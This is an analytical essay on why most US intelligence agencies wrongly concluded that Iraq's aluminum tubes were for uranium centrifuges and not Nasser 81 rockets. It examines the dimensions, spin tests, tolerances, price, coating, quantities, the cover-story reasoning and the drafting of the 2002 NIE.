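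The idea that Iraq settled for whatever centrifuge it could build also doesn't explain why it ordered these particular tubes. If Iraq had fallen back on aluminum for its centrifuges, it could have ordered tubes 100 millimeters across, the size of the rotor it had already tested. Its agents insisted on 81 millimeters even though the supplier could offer a smaller standard size, which suggests that someone in Baghdad needed exactly 81. The Nasser 81 rocket required that diameter, and no known Iraqi centrifuge design did.

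By Albright's account, Joe, the CIA analyst behind much of the centrifuge case, argued to the IAEA in July 2001 that a tube, once cut and thinned, would resemble an old Zippe rotor, particularly in its mass. DOE's experts had earlier told him that his calculation left out the end caps and an internal baffle, both of which a rotor needs. He added them and offset their weight by assuming a much thinner wall. This restored the match, but he had to give up his original assumption that Iraq could use the tubes with little change except to their length.

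When Joe briefed the IAEA again on 22 January 2003, he showed a table that compared the tubes with a Beams centrifuge and a Zippe centrifuge. The table had no column for the rocket, although he was known to have its dimensions. A participant asked which Zippe centrifuge he meant, and Joe answered, "THE Zippe centrifuge." When the participant pressed him, he agreed that there had been several, with different lengths and diameters, and that he had picked the one that fitted his conclusion.

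Albright heard this from opponents of the CIA's view, but the weakness in the method is clear without their testimony. An analyst who can choose among several designs and also adjust the tube will nearly always find a match, so a match found that way is weak evidence of what the buyer intended. Analysts had no such freedom with the Nasser 81 rocket, because it had a single set of dimensions and the tubes matched them without adjustment. A table that omitted the rocket hid this difference from anyone who did not already know about it, and according to one US participant, senior officials also saw the table.

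### Oak Ridge's estimate of the machines required

Centrifuge specialists at the CIA and DOE agreed that the tubes' suitability depended on whether the bore was wide enough for the gas to flow properly and whether the walls were too thick. WINPAC asked DOE's Oak Ridge laboratory for help in assessing the bore. According to the commission, the laboratory concluded that tubes of this diameter could enrich uranium, but not well. Iraq's carbon-fiber prototype from before the Gulf War had four to five times the separating capacity of a machine built around an 81-millimeter tube.

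Oak Ridge estimated that Iraq would need between 10,000 and 14,000 machines with the aluminum tubes to make enough uranium for one weapon a year. Each machine of the earlier type had four or five times the capacity, which implies that roughly 2,000 to 3,500 of them would produce the same amount. These figures come from calculation, because DOE never physically tested the tubes.

The CIA did not dispute that the centrifuge would perform poorly. In the October 2002 NIE, it estimated that Iraq would need 25,000 centrifuges for two weapons a year, or 12,500 for each, in the middle of Oak Ridge's range. Although the two sides agreed on the size of the plant, they disagreed about whether Iraq would choose to build it.

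DOE's experts found that choice very hard to believe. Each machine needs its own bearings, casing and two end caps, so a plant of 25,000 machines would have needed 50,000 end caps, and Iraq could not legally import many of the materials. Albright adds that the time spent developing a new design and building so many machines would have exposed the program to discovery before it produced much uranium. In 2001, colleagues at Oak Ridge asked Houston Wood, a centrifuge specialist at the University of Virginia, for an independent opinion. He also concluded that the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges.

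The number of machines needed might have been higher still. Some specialists expected such a narrow machine to lose more gas from the top of the rotor than Iraq's proven designs did, and small losses add up over a long chain of machines. E. von Halle, a retired enrichment expert from Oak Ridge, calculated the effect in 2003 for a comparable machine. Albright applied his result to the CIA's figure of 25,000 machines. A loss of one part in a thousand would raise that figure to about 43,000, and twice that loss to more than 65,000. Nobody measured the losses of a real machine built from these tubes, so these results show only how sensitive the estimate was.

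These points made the centrifuge explanation less probable but did not exclude it. Governments sometimes choose inefficient methods, particularly when they cannot get better ones, and an argument from inefficiency depends on guessing what Iraqi planners would find reasonable. DOE's better evidence was the tubes' exact match with the Nasser 81 rocket, which required no such guess.

### The spin tests

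WINPAC also wanted to know whether the tubes could survive the speed of a centrifuge, and the CIA hired a contractor to spin them. In the first test a tube reached 60,000 revolutions per minute. The October 2002 NIE reported this result as a rough indication that the tubes were suitable and said that tests at higher speeds would follow. The contractor had not balanced the tube beforehand, a step the NIE itself called critical for running at full speed.

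In the first test, the tube spun at 60,000 revolutions per minute, while an 81-millimeter tube reaches its limit at roughly 94,000. The wall moves at about 250 meters per second at the test speed and about 400 at the limit. Because stress grows with the square of the speed, the tube bore only about two-fifths of the stress it would have faced at the limit.

The contractors ran the further tests in January 2003, and their first findings suggested the tubes were not strong enough. The CIA objected that the contractors had not separated failures of the tubes from failures of the test equipment. The contractors then supplied a correction with new data, which the CIA took as proof that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions per minute. At that speed, the stress on the wall is about nine-tenths of the limiting stress, so the test would have been much more demanding.

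A former senior intelligence official told the commission that the tests were "like throwing a lighted match into gasoline." The CIA issued its report on the tests in January 2003, reissued it with corrections in May and issued it again in June. DOE's analysts studied the corrected results and concluded in May, two months after the invasion, that they did not support the CIA's claim.

The CIA had reason to question its contractors' first findings, because a test may reveal nothing about the tube if the rig breaks. But the agency applied this scrutiny to a result that went against its view, after putting a favorable result from an unbalanced tube into the NIE. The underlying data remain classified, so outsiders cannot judge whether the correction was sound.

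Even an undisputed success would have given the agencies little evidence of what Iraq wanted the tubes for, since they already agreed that Iraq could turn them into rotors. Iraq had bought the same metal for rockets in the 1980s, and any sound tube from the old stock at Nassr should have performed about as well. So a good result was nearly as likely if the tubes were meant for rockets as if they were meant for centrifuges. Failure would have been more informative, because a tube too weak to spin could not have become a rotor without deeper changes.

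In June 2003 the *Financial Times* reported that France had spun one of the tubes at 98,000 revolutions per minute, which is close to the alloy's limit. A senior IAEA official asked French officials about the story, and they told him nobody had done the experiment. The IAEA official suggested to Albright that the figure might have been an estimate.

### Why the Army's rocket specialists were wrong

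The rocket question was easier than the centrifuge question because it required only a comparison with a weapon Iraq had already declared. Yet in September 2002 NGIC, the Army's center for conventional weapons, judged it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were meant for rocket motor casings. Its analysts objected to the metal, the wall thickness and the tight tolerances.

The objection to the metal was plainly mistaken. Defense Department rocket engineers identified fourteen countries that had made rockets of 7075-T6, including Russia and Switzerland. The United States also used it in the Hydra 70, a military helicopter rocket whose Mark 66 motor has a casing made of a 7075-T6 tube 70 millimeters across. The Medusa was a lightweight rocket first developed for aircraft to fire at ground targets, and NGIC later conceded in written testimony to the Senate that such rockets typically have casings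 of this alloy.

In November 2001 the DIA wrote in its digest that 7075-T6 aluminum "could be an acceptable metal for small rocket motor bodies" and based its doubts that the tubes were for rockets on their other features. By September 2002, the CIA and the DIA were treating the alloy itself as a sign of a nuclear purpose. Nothing in the public record about rocket metals had changed in between to justify this.

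Joe also argued that the alloy was "excessively strong" for a rocket. The CIA believed that Iraq would have chosen a weaker and cheaper aluminum from the 6000 series if it had wanted casings. Albright replies that 7075-T6 is about 50 percent stronger and adds only about 30 percent to the cost of a tube, and that the tube is a small part of the cost of a rocket. He also says that the casing was already working near the limit of its material. An engineer who copied the Medusa but used a weaker metal would have taken a serious risk for little gain.

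NGIC's analysts thought 3.3-millimeter walls were too thick for a motor casing, but their objection rested on ignorance of the Iraqi rocket. The Nasser 81 had walls of exactly 3.3 millimeters, and NGIC's two main rocket analysts told the commission that they had not known its dimensions. The Iraqi tubes would have seemed needlessly heavy compared with the American Hydra 70, whose walls are only 1.8 millimeters thick, but the public record does not show whether NGIC's analysts made that comparison.

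They had also called the Iraqi tubes' tolerances excessive without knowing what tolerances the Nasser 81, the Medusa or comparable US rockets required. They had no data on the rocket Iraq actually made when they assessed whether the tubes were suitable for a rocket.

The analysts said they had no access to the IAEA's information and had never received DOE's reports, and NGIC said it had not received Iraq's 1996 declaration. If so, the agencies that held the information were partly at fault. Albright quotes an expert who suspected that the CIA had not given NGIC the full facts. The commission did not consider any of this a sufficient excuse. DOE had circulated the dimensions within the government in August 2001, more than a year before NGIC's assessment, and the commission held that specialists in conventional weapons could and should have looked harder.

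The analysts also seem to have asked the wrong question, which was whether a competent designer would choose such a tube for a rocket. Iraq had measured and copied an Italian casing instead of designing its own, so the tubes could be heavier or stronger than a new design required and still be exactly what the factory needed. DOE's specialists reasoned similarly when they argued that no competent designer would choose the tubes for a centrifuge. They reached the right answer, but unlike NGIC, they had also compared the tubes with the Nasser 81.

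The Medusa's specifications could have shown whether Iraq's requirements were unusual for this rocket or part of the original design. A CIA officer suggested obtaining them, but the CIA turned the suggestion down in early September 2002, about a month before the agencies issued the NIE. It said it did not need the information because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. The commission called this "a textbook example of an agency prematurely closing off an avenue of investigation."

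Refusing to ask for the rocket's specifications made sense only if the conclusion was already certain. The specifications could have disproved the CIA's conclusion, which depended on the tubes being wrong for a rocket, so they were most useful while the question was still in dispute. Asking would also have been easy, since the manufacturer was in Italy, a NATO ally. By late November 2002, NGIC had learned that the Nasser 81 derived from the Medusa. Its analysts noted in a paper dated 25 November that efforts to get the specifications had so far failed, and they still concluded that the tubes were probably for centrifuges.

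The CIA obtained the specifications from the Italians in November 2003, eight months after the invasion began. The Italian specifications were slightly less strict than those Iraq had sought and slightly stricter than those of comparable US rockets.

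## What tolerances, price, quantity and secrecy could prove

The tubes' dimensions fit the rocket better than a centrifuge, so much of the case for centrifuges came to depend on indirect evidence, such as how precisely Iraq wanted the tubes made, what it would pay, how many it ordered and how it went about buying them. In the 2002 NIE, CIA and DIA analysts judged that the cost and tolerances, like the metal and dimensions, far exceeded what any non-nuclear use required.

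### The tolerances

A tolerance is how far a buyer will let a part deviate from a stated dimension. If a buyer asks for a tube wall 3.3 millimeters thick with a tolerance of 0.1 millimeters, the wall must measure between 3.2 and 3.4 millimeters everywhere on the tube. Tighter tolerances cost more, so it is reasonable to ask why a buyer wants them.

In November 2001 the DIA called a tolerance of 0.1 millimeters along a 900-millimeter tube excessive for a rocket, reasoning that a solid propellant charge does not need such a straight, smooth surface around it. The argument became prominent only in 2002, after US agencies had learned of later orders with stricter requirements. Joe, the CIA's main advocate of the centrifuge explanation, had not raised it with the IAEA in July 2001, according to Albright. In September 2002 officials told reporters that the earlier tubes had been less clearly suited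 to nuclear use. But the CIA had already judged that those tubes, which had rough interiors, were for centrifuges.

Colin Powell emphasized Iraq's later tube orders in his speech to the Security Council in February 2003. He described "a progression to higher and higher levels of specification" and asked why Iraq would take such trouble over something that would soon be shrapnel. But the tubes were for the rocket's motor, which has to work for the warhead to reach its target.

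IAEA inspectors examined the ordering records in Baghdad and found five versions of the same order. Albright reports that the first trader's order, typed with handwritten notes, had tighter tolerances for outer diameter and wall thickness than Iraq's order of the 1980s, and added a requirement for roundness. Later versions added one for straightness. The wall tolerance in the first trader's order was ten times stricter than in the 1980s, but Iraq relaxed it to five times stricter in the orders that followed. That loosening is hard to reconcile with Powell's description.

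The inspectors also found the engineer who had set the tolerances. He told them he wanted to make the rockets more accurate and stop them from jamming in the launcher, as one had done in a test before blowing up. He worried that a flawed tube would swell during firing and stick. He was not responsible for the overall cost, so he had little reason to avoid tight tolerances. US Navy researchers had also considered tighter tolerances, for the rear of the Hydra 70's motor tube, to reduce the rockets' scatter. They chose instead to make the rocket spin faster as it left the launcher, which was cheaper and more effective, but one of them told Albright that tighter tolerances would also have improved accuracy.

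After the war, the Iraq Survey Group traced most of the disputed figures to a 17-member committee. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who ran the Military Industrialization Commission, had formed it in 2000 to address the rocket's poor accuracy. Its members concluded that differences between rockets caused variations in range, and decided that the mass of the rocket body could vary by only 30 grams. The table gives the specifications on an earlier Iraqi drawing and those set after the committee's work.

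| Property of the finished tube | 1993 drawing | After the 2000 committee |
|---|---|---|
| Outer diameter (mm) | 81.0, plus or minus 0.2 | 81.0, plus 0 or minus 0.1 |
| Inner diameter (mm) | 74.4, plus 0.1 or minus 0.3 | 74.4, plus 0.1 or minus 0 |
| Length (mm) | 868, plus 0.2 or minus 0 | 868, plus or minus 0.3 |
| Mass (g) | 1,820, plus or minus 100 | 1,828, plus or minus 30 |

A simple calculation supports this account. Under the new specifications, the wall could be 3.2 to 3.3 millimeters thick. Over a length of 868 millimeters, that difference changes the mass by about 60 grams, the full range allowed by a limit of plus or minus 30 grams. An engineer working back from the mass would therefore get these diameters. But he could also have set the diameters first and calculated the mass from them, so the match does not prove the account. The committee also loosened the tolerance on length,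 which would be odd if its members wanted precision for its own sake.

Some of the strictness had no engineering purpose. Officials at Tho al-Fiqar, a state company involved in making the rocket, asked for an eccentricity of 0.05 millimeters. Eccentricity measures how uneven the wall thickness is around the tube. The rocket reportedly needed only 0.1, but the officials wanted to be sure that imported tubes would pass military inspection after machining. When Iraq tightened this figure in early 2002, US analysts correctly thought that a rocket did not require it, but they had not considered that a production engineer might fear being blamed for rejected parts. According to *Case Study*, the Iraq Survey Group also found a report that some engineers asked for tight specifications in order to look effective.

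The rocket explanation had problems. Iraq had built earlier rockets from tubes that did not meet the new specifications, and in the months before the war it accepted Iraqi-made tubes that also fell short. The best tolerance its workshops could hold on the outer diameter was plus 0.2 or minus 0.1 millimeters. An Iraqi letter to the IAEA in March 2003 wrongly claimed that rockets made from the old tubes met the new specifications. The committee's own chairman blamed the rockets' scatter on the nozzle and misaligned parts, not on differences in mass. The Iraq Survey Group acknowledged that these facts raised questions about whether the rocket needed such precise tubes.

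A rocket probably did not need such tight tolerances, but this does little to support the centrifuge explanation, because the precision made no better sense for a centrifuge. The commission reports that DOE's analysts also found the specifications excessive for a rocket. They pointed out that the tolerances were looser than those Iraq had earlier used for centrifuges and than people normally want in fast-spinning machinery. Iraq would also have had to rework the tubes to use them in centrifuges. In Joe's version of the design, machinists would have cut the wall from 3.3 millimeters to 1.0, removing more than two-thirds of the metal and much of the precision Iraq had paid for.

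DOE also told the Senate that inexperienced engineers commonly set tolerances too tight when they copy equipment. Albright adds that Iraqi technicians had done this in the 1980s when they ordered centrifuge parts abroad. Since Iraqis over-specified parts for both rockets and centrifuges, the tubes' overly tight tolerances were weak evidence for either use.

### The price and the coating

The agencies wrote in the NIE that Iraq had paid "up to" $17.50 a tube, which they considered a high price that showed the purchase had high priority. According to *Case Study*, a US manufacturer then told DOE that such a tube would cost $19.27 without the tight tolerances.

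The quotation shows that $17.50 a tube was not extravagant, but it does not establish what Iraq should have paid, because American and Chinese manufacturing costs differ. The first Iraqi trader had a budget of $15 a tube. When a second trader took over, the same money would buy only 54,000 tubes instead of 60,000, or about $16.70 each. Albright found that these prices were comparable to what Iraq had paid for similar tubes in the 1980s, and that the tighter tolerances in the orders after the first trader's added only a few dollars.

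The buyers did not treat the tubes as urgent either. Muntasir Awni, who owned the second trading company, told inspectors that he was under far more pressure to complete a plant for ammonium perchlorate, an ingredient of solid rocket propellant. He also expected to make more money from the plant.

The agencies drew opposite conclusions from the tubes' anodized coating. The DIA wrote in 2001 that anodizing would protect the tubes against uranium hexafluoride, a highly reactive gas. In September 2002 the US Department of Energy answered that bare aluminum already resists the gas, both in rotors and in the thousands of feet of piping that connect them. It added that an anodized layer would introduce uncertainties that designers would have to resolve before they could run the machine. Gernot Zippe, whose rotors the CIA used as the model for much of its case, said that fluorine would strip the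 layer off.

DOE's analysts had also heard that the tube samples were anodized on the outside but not on the inside, where the gas would be. Powell later described a newer batch coated on both surfaces. Even with those tubes, machinists thinning the walls for a rotor would have removed the coating wherever they cut.

In a rocket, the coating keeps aluminum parts from damaging each other's surfaces as they slide past during launch, and it slows corrosion in storage. Iraq had good reason to worry about corrosion. It had lost much of its uncoated stock from the 1980s that way, and the 114,000 tubes it was now seeking would have been enough for more than eleven years at about 10,000 rockets a year. According to the Iraq Survey Group, a Baghdad engineer, Sami Ibrahim, had studied the corroded tubes and blamed the way workers had stacked them outdoors, lying flat and touching each other. The requirements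 for careful shipping came from his recommendations. One later order specified that the tubes be shipped upright, which the IAEA thought was probably to let rainwater drain out.

A rocket engineer could have managed without anodizing, since the US Navy paints the Hydra 70's motor instead. The anodized coating is still better evidence for rockets than the price is, because it solved a problem Iraq was known to have with its rockets and would have created one in a centrifuge.

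### The number of tubes

The size of the orders alarmed the CIA's analysts, who thought Iraq was about to build a huge enrichment plant. DOE, the State Department's analysts and the IAEA thought the same quantities suggested rockets.

The orders were too large for a centrifuge plant. Iraq was seeking 114,000 tubes, more than four times the 25,000 machines in the CIA's estimate. A Zippe rotor of this diameter would be less than about 400 millimeters long, so machinists could have cut two from each tube. Even if they had spoiled half the tubes, Iraq would have had more than twice the rotors it needed. *Case Study* gives another estimate, that the tubes would have been enough for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, which could have produced material for eight to ten weapons a year. DOE noted that no country secretly developing nuclear weapons had run that many machines.

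The number of tubes Iraq sought was ordinary for artillery rockets, since it had bought 160,000 such tubes in the 1980s. An analyst who knew that figure would have expected another large order once the stock ran down.

The total also overstates what Iraq wanted at any one time, because about half of it was the first trader's unfilled contract. A foreign intelligence service that noticed each approach to a new supplier could easily have mistaken repeated attempts to fill one contract for a growing number of separate purchases. In his speech, Powell cited attempts in eleven countries. The number was that high partly because earlier attempts had failed, though it sounded like a measure of Iraq's determination.

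### Secrecy

Iraq did hide the purchase. It worked through private traders, one of whom sent the Australian supplier a false letter about the tubes' use. Muntasir Awni signed his faxes with a code name, Abu Arjun, and appeared in internal papers under another. National Review reproduced a passage, apparently from the memoirs of George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time, that calls the purchase clandestine. In that account, an Iraqi agent tried to get the seized tubes released by saying they were for race-car components in Lebanon.

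Iraq did little to conceal its attempts to buy the tubes. Albright reports that Awni's office often faxed foreign companies the exact dimensions and tolerances, and that requests for bids sometimes appeared on aluminum-industry websites. Awni told inspectors that his contract carried no special security instructions. When he sent papers by courier, it was for convenience. The company Iraq hired to salvage the old tubes wrote unclassified reports, whereas Iraq had kept its pre-1991 centrifuge work secret.

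Analysts at the US Department of Energy compared this behavior with other Iraqi purchases. They found that security was normal for Iraq's military and industrial buying and lower than they would expect for weapons of mass destruction. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, made the same point in its dissent to the NIE, citing an "atypical lack of attention to operational security" (quoted by the Carnegie Endowment). INR also cited the very large quantities and the way Iraq had tested the tubes.

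Sanctions gave Iraq a reason for some secrecy whatever the tubes were for, so lax security was better evidence of their purpose than secrecy was. Iraq would probably have been more careful with the specifications for a program it was desperate to conceal than for one that only had to get around an embargo. The lax security therefore favored rockets, but only moderately, because people in secret programs can also be careless.

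### The parts that analysts did not see

A plant of the size the CIA had in mind would also have needed tens of thousands of bearings, casings and end caps. According to Albright, no one detected Iraq buying them in such numbers, and neither the inspectors nor the postwar investigators found any trace of such orders.

How much this absence proves depends on how likely the agencies were to notice such purchases. They had found the tubes without much difficulty, which suggests that they would have found at least some of the other parts if Iraq had bought them in the same way. But Iraq might have hidden those orders better, or planned to make the parts at home or buy them later, once it had secured the rotors. The lack of known purchases was therefore good evidence against a centrifuge plant already under construction and weaker evidence against one still being planned.

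Iraq did seek some equipment that would have suited a centrifuge program. In the NIE, the agencies pointed to magnets, machine tools and high-speed balancing machines. *Case Study* adds that a company involved in the first tube order was looking for machines for high-speed spin tests, and that another involved in buying tubes was looking for balancing machines. These searches deserved attention because centrifuge rotors need precise balancing.

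All of this equipment had other uses, however, and the agencies had no direct evidence that Iraq wanted it for nuclear work. The sources on the magnets said Iraq probably wanted them for its missile program. A trading company that buys for several state factories will also seek unrelated goods. The Indian firm behind the later tube orders, for example, also helped supply the ammonium perchlorate plant.

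### Weighing the signs together

Likelihood ratios can compare these signs, just as they measured the match in dimensions. An analyst who starts with some belief about the odds can update it with the formula

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

A ratio of 1 does not change the odds, however striking the evidence looks. The table works through an example using only invented numbers. It begins with an analyst who distrusts Iraq so deeply that, before looking at the tubes, he thinks they are four times as likely to be for centrifuges as for rockets.

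| Evidence | Probability if for centrifuges (invented) | Probability if for rockets (invented) | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards, centrifuges to rockets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 4 to 1 |
| The tubes could become rotors | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.1 for centrifuges | 4.4 to 1 |
| The tubes exactly match a declared rocket | 0.05 | 1.00 | 20 for rockets | 1 to 4.5 |
| No one saw orders for bearings, casings or end caps | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.5 for rockets | 1 to 11 |

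All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in a centrifuge, but this hardly helps determine whether Iraq wanted them for centrifuges or rockets. A tube strong and wide enough for the Nasser 81 rocket would almost always be usable in a centrifuge too, after machining. The agreement did matter for deciding whether the tubes were dangerous.

The match with the rocket changes the odds a great deal because few buyers of rotors would have produced it by chance. With these numbers, an analyst who began 80 percent sure the tubes were for centrifuges would end about 8 percent sure. Someone who thought 0.05 was too low and doubled it to 0.10 would still end with odds of more than five to one for rockets.

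An analyst could add the tolerances, the price and the coating to the table, but multiplying their ratios would be a mistake unless each sign added something new. The tolerances and the price are closely connected, since precise tubes cost more. Treating a tight tolerance and a high price as separate signs can count the same precision twice, which is one way a long list of weak signs can look like a strong case.

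### The cover story

Analysts who thought Iraq had chosen the rocket's dimensions as a disguise could accept that the tubes matched the rocket and still believe they were meant for centrifuges. *Case Study* reports that the Army's rocket specialists at NGIC called Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets "a poorly disguised cover story" and reasoned that Iraq was making it because it knew its real plans had been discovered. The CIA told senior officials that Iraq had established a cover story to hide the tubes' nuclear use and might be exploiting press reports of the dispute among US agencies.

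Deception can be included in the calculation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in five buyers of rotors would disguise the order as rocket parts and that the rest would choose the rocket's dimensions only one time in twenty. The probability of the match if the tubes were for centrifuges then rises from 0.05 to

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24.

The match now favors rockets by about four to one instead of twenty to one. The analyst in the table, who put the odds at 4.4 to 1 for centrifuges before considering the match, would end up at roughly even odds. Suspicion of a disguise therefore weakens the evidence for rockets considerably, but it cannot turn the match into evidence for centrifuges. Even if every buyer of rotors would have used this disguise, the match would be certain under both explanations, and the analyst's odds would stay at 4.4 to 1.

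NGIC and the CIA went further and counted signs of a rocket program as signs of a centrifuge program. This breaks a basic rule of probability. If C is the centrifuge explanation and E is a piece of evidence, such as an Iraqi claim that the tubes are for rockets, then

P(C) = P(C | E) × P(E) + P(C | not E) × P(not E).

The probability of a hypothesis before looking for a piece of evidence is an average of its probability with that evidence and its probability without it. If finding the evidence would raise the probability, not finding it must lower it. An analyst who becomes more suspicious when Iraq says the tubes are for rockets should therefore become less suspicious when Iraq says nothing. Nobody appears to have reasoned that way, and the CIA did not count silence in Iraq's favor, since it told policymakers that it had little information on Iraq's programs and suggested that Iraqi concealment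 was partly responsible.

The cover story theory also had problems. Iraq had declared the rocket and its tubes in 1996, six years before the American press reported the dispute that Iraq was supposedly exploiting. When the Australian supplier asked about the tubes, Iraq's agents told him a story about car parts, not rockets. Even if Iraq meant the rocket story for inspectors and the car story for suppliers, the rocket story would not have got the tubes through, because the arms embargo also barred Iraq from importing rocket parts. Ja'far Diya Ja'far, who had led Iraq's nuclear weapons program before 1991, told the Iraq Survey Group after the war that a rocket cover story would have been of little use because Iraq had trouble importing anything. His accounts varied, and he had an interest in denying a nuclear purpose, but this argument does not depend on trusting him.

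Analysts still had good reason to suspect deception. In November 1990 US agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer. Iraq then hid documents and equipment from the inspectors. In the summer of 1991, after the IAEA confronted it with evidence, it admitted to large enrichment programs, but it did not disclose its centrifuge work more fully until Hussein Kamil, who had directed the concealment, defected in 1995. Iraq never handed over all the centrifuge documents it had obtained from German engineers. The WMD Commission thought it reasonable for analysts to start with the hypothesis that Iraq was still hiding something, but criticized them for letting that hypothesis become a presumption that evidence could no longer change.

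This history justified starting with a high probability that the tubes were for centrifuges, and distrusting Iraq's statements. It gave much less reason to discount facts that others had checked, such as the rockets that IAEA inspectors had seen in 1996. It also gave analysts some idea of what a hidden centrifuge program would look like, because Iraq had bought its earlier centrifuge parts very secretly. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the earlier program, told Albright after the invasion that he would have organized far better security than the buyers of the tubes had.

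Someone who still suspected a disguise could have said in advance what would prove the suspicion wrong. To hide a rotor program inside a rocket program, Iraq would have had to take tubes from the rocket factory. Inspectors could have checked for missing tubes by comparing the number delivered with the rockets built and the tubes scrapped, but there were no inspectors in Iraq until November 2002.

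## How most US agencies reached the wrong conclusion

In October 2002, the month before inspectors returned to Iraq, most US intelligence agencies judged in the NIE that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges and was restarting its nuclear weapons program. DOE's analysts had been objecting since April 2001.

### From possible use to intended use

The agencies had expected Iraq to build centrifuges long before the first reports of the tubes. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* recounts that in 1994 they agreed Iraq was determined to rebuild its nuclear program in secret and would most likely choose the gas centrifuge. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a weapon, but they could not tell whether it had started. As late as December 2000 they saw no sign of major steps. The first reports of the tubes came three months later and seemed to confirm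 what analysts already believed. According to Albright, some CIA officials saw the tubes as the first "in your hands" proof of an Iraqi centrifuge program.

The CIA took a position quickly, writing on 14 June 2001 that the tubes' dimensions matched those of a 1950s Zippe centrifuge. *Technical Difficulties* (Levi 2004), a Brookings Institution commentary, called this "transparent nonsense" and cited a Senate inquiry that had found no such match with any of Zippe's designs. On 30 June the CIA predicted that Iraq would claim a conventional or civilian use. It conceded that such a use "cannot be discounted" but maintained that the tubes' specifications far exceeded those of any known conventional weapon, including 81-millimeter rockets. Within months of the first reports, its analysts had considered the right kind of rocket and were already treating it as an excuse Iraq would offer.

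Over the next fifteen months, the CIA described the tubes to senior officials many times. The commission collected these descriptions, which alternated between what the tubes could be used for and what Iraq intended to use them for.

| Date | How the CIA described the tubes |
|---|---|
| 20 June 2001 | "More consistent" with a centrifuge, with other uses still under consideration |
| 24 November 2001 | The subject of "divergent views" about their intended use |
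| 15 December 2001 | "Destined for use in Iraqi gas centrifuges" |
| 11 January 2002 | "An integral part of Iraq's centrifuge program" |
| 12 March 2002 | "Suitable" for centrifuges |
| 1 August 2002 | "Best suited" for a centrifuge, with no account of other agencies' views |
| 28 August 2002 | Proof of "clear intent to produce weapons-capable fissile material" (talking points for a cabinet-level meeting) |
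| 30 September 2002 | "Compelling evidence" that Iraq had renewed its enrichment program |

An official who read only these papers would have had trouble telling which claims the agencies shared. All the agencies accepted that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, but DOE and the State Department's analysts disputed both that the tubes were well suited to that use and that Iraq intended it. When the CIA did report the disagreement, it also accurately pointed out what the agencies agreed on. This made the dispute look smaller than it was, because the fact that the tubes could be used in centrifuges was almost no evidence that Iraq wanted them for that purpose.

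The commission used the term "layering" for basing one judgment on another without carrying forward the doubts about the earlier one. The CIA's conclusion that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program depended on the disputed inference that Iraq wanted the tubes for rotors. The forecast that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade depended on both the inference and the conclusion.

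NGIC's mistaken opinion about rockets made the CIA more confident. The CIA's paper of 30 September 2002 acknowledged that "some" in the intelligence agencies thought a conventional use more likely. It then cited NGIC, which it called the "national experts on conventional military systems," as having found such a use highly unlikely. NGIC's finding seemed to be independent confirmation, but it was based on the wrong comparison. Levi reports that NGIC drew up a chart comparing the tubes with two American rocket motors, the Mark 40 and the Hydra 70's Mark 66. The tubes differed greatly from both, and NGIC took this as a sign that Iraq intended something more sophisticated. NGIC's analysts later told the commission that they had not known the tolerances of comparable US rockets, which is hard to reconcile with the chart.

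The CIA also had a reason to discount DOE's technical objection. A person who attended classified briefings told Albright that the CIA blamed DOE for underestimating Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 and thought DOE was repeating the error. The CIA could therefore attribute the objection to habitual caution, although DOE's past caution had little bearing on whether it had measured a rocket correctly.

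Some of the criticism may not have reached Washington intact. Two senior IAEA officials told Albright that Joe, the CIA analyst who briefed them in July 2001, had reported back that the IAEA supported him. Even if he did, officials also had a cable that the US mission in Vienna sent the State Department on 27 July 2001, which described the IAEA's actual view. The commission later cited that view as agreeing with DOE's.

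### How the agencies wrote the estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) normally takes several months. A senior intelligence officer defines the question and oversees a draft, representatives of the agencies argue over it in several rounds of meetings, outside readers comment, and a board under the CIA's director approves the result. On 9 September 2002 Senator Richard Durbin asked for an NIE on Iraq's weapons within three weeks. The agencies had time for only one long meeting, on 25 September.

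The CIA could have avoided some of this haste. In July the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee requested an estimate covering Iraq's weapons, but the CIA's congressional office never passed the request to the officers who would have written it. Those officers told the commission that more time would not have changed the conclusions. This is plausible for the tubes, since the CIA and the DIA had already held their view for about a year.

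According to Albright, roughly ten agencies took part, with one vote each. The CIA and the DIA had the support of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the agency that analyzes satellite images, now called the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). Albright also counts several military intelligence services in the majority. DOE and INR dissented. An NSA official later told the commission that the NSA had taken no position on the tubes, but people who attended the meeting remembered it siding with the CIA and not objecting when the chair recorded its support.

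The CIA's head of analysis and production complained to the commission that in an NIE the "FBI has the same vote as the DOE." Peter Zimmerman, a scientific adviser to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, remarked that majority votes make poor science. The NSA and NGA were not centrifuge specialists, and the commission found that intercepts and satellite images had generally been of little help on the nuclear question, although part of what the intercepts contributed remains classified. If an agency would have sided with the CIA whatever the tubes were for, its vote was no evidence of their purpose.

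To correct the result, someone had to check whether NGIC had looked at the Iraqi rocket. Giving specialists more votes would not have been enough. The CIA had its own former centrifuge engineer, and NGIC was the government's recognized authority on conventional weapons. If only recognized experts had been counted, DOE and the CIA would still have disagreed about centrifuges, and NGIC's opinion on rockets would have gone unchallenged.

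DOE and INR both rejected the centrifuge explanation, but they disagreed about Iraq's nuclear program as a whole.

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough without the tubes? | Was Iraq restarting its nuclear program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| NSA and NGA | Yes | No separate view on record | Yes |
| DOE | No | Yes | Yes |
| INR | No | No | No; at most a limited effort |

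The NIE reported that "most agencies" believed Iraq was restarting its nuclear program. The phrase hid that the CIA and DOE had reached this conclusion for incompatible reasons. The CIA would not have reached it without the tubes, while DOE thought the tubes had nothing to do with the program. A reader who trusted DOE on the tubes and the CIA on the weakness of the other evidence would have agreed with INR, the only agency that dissented.

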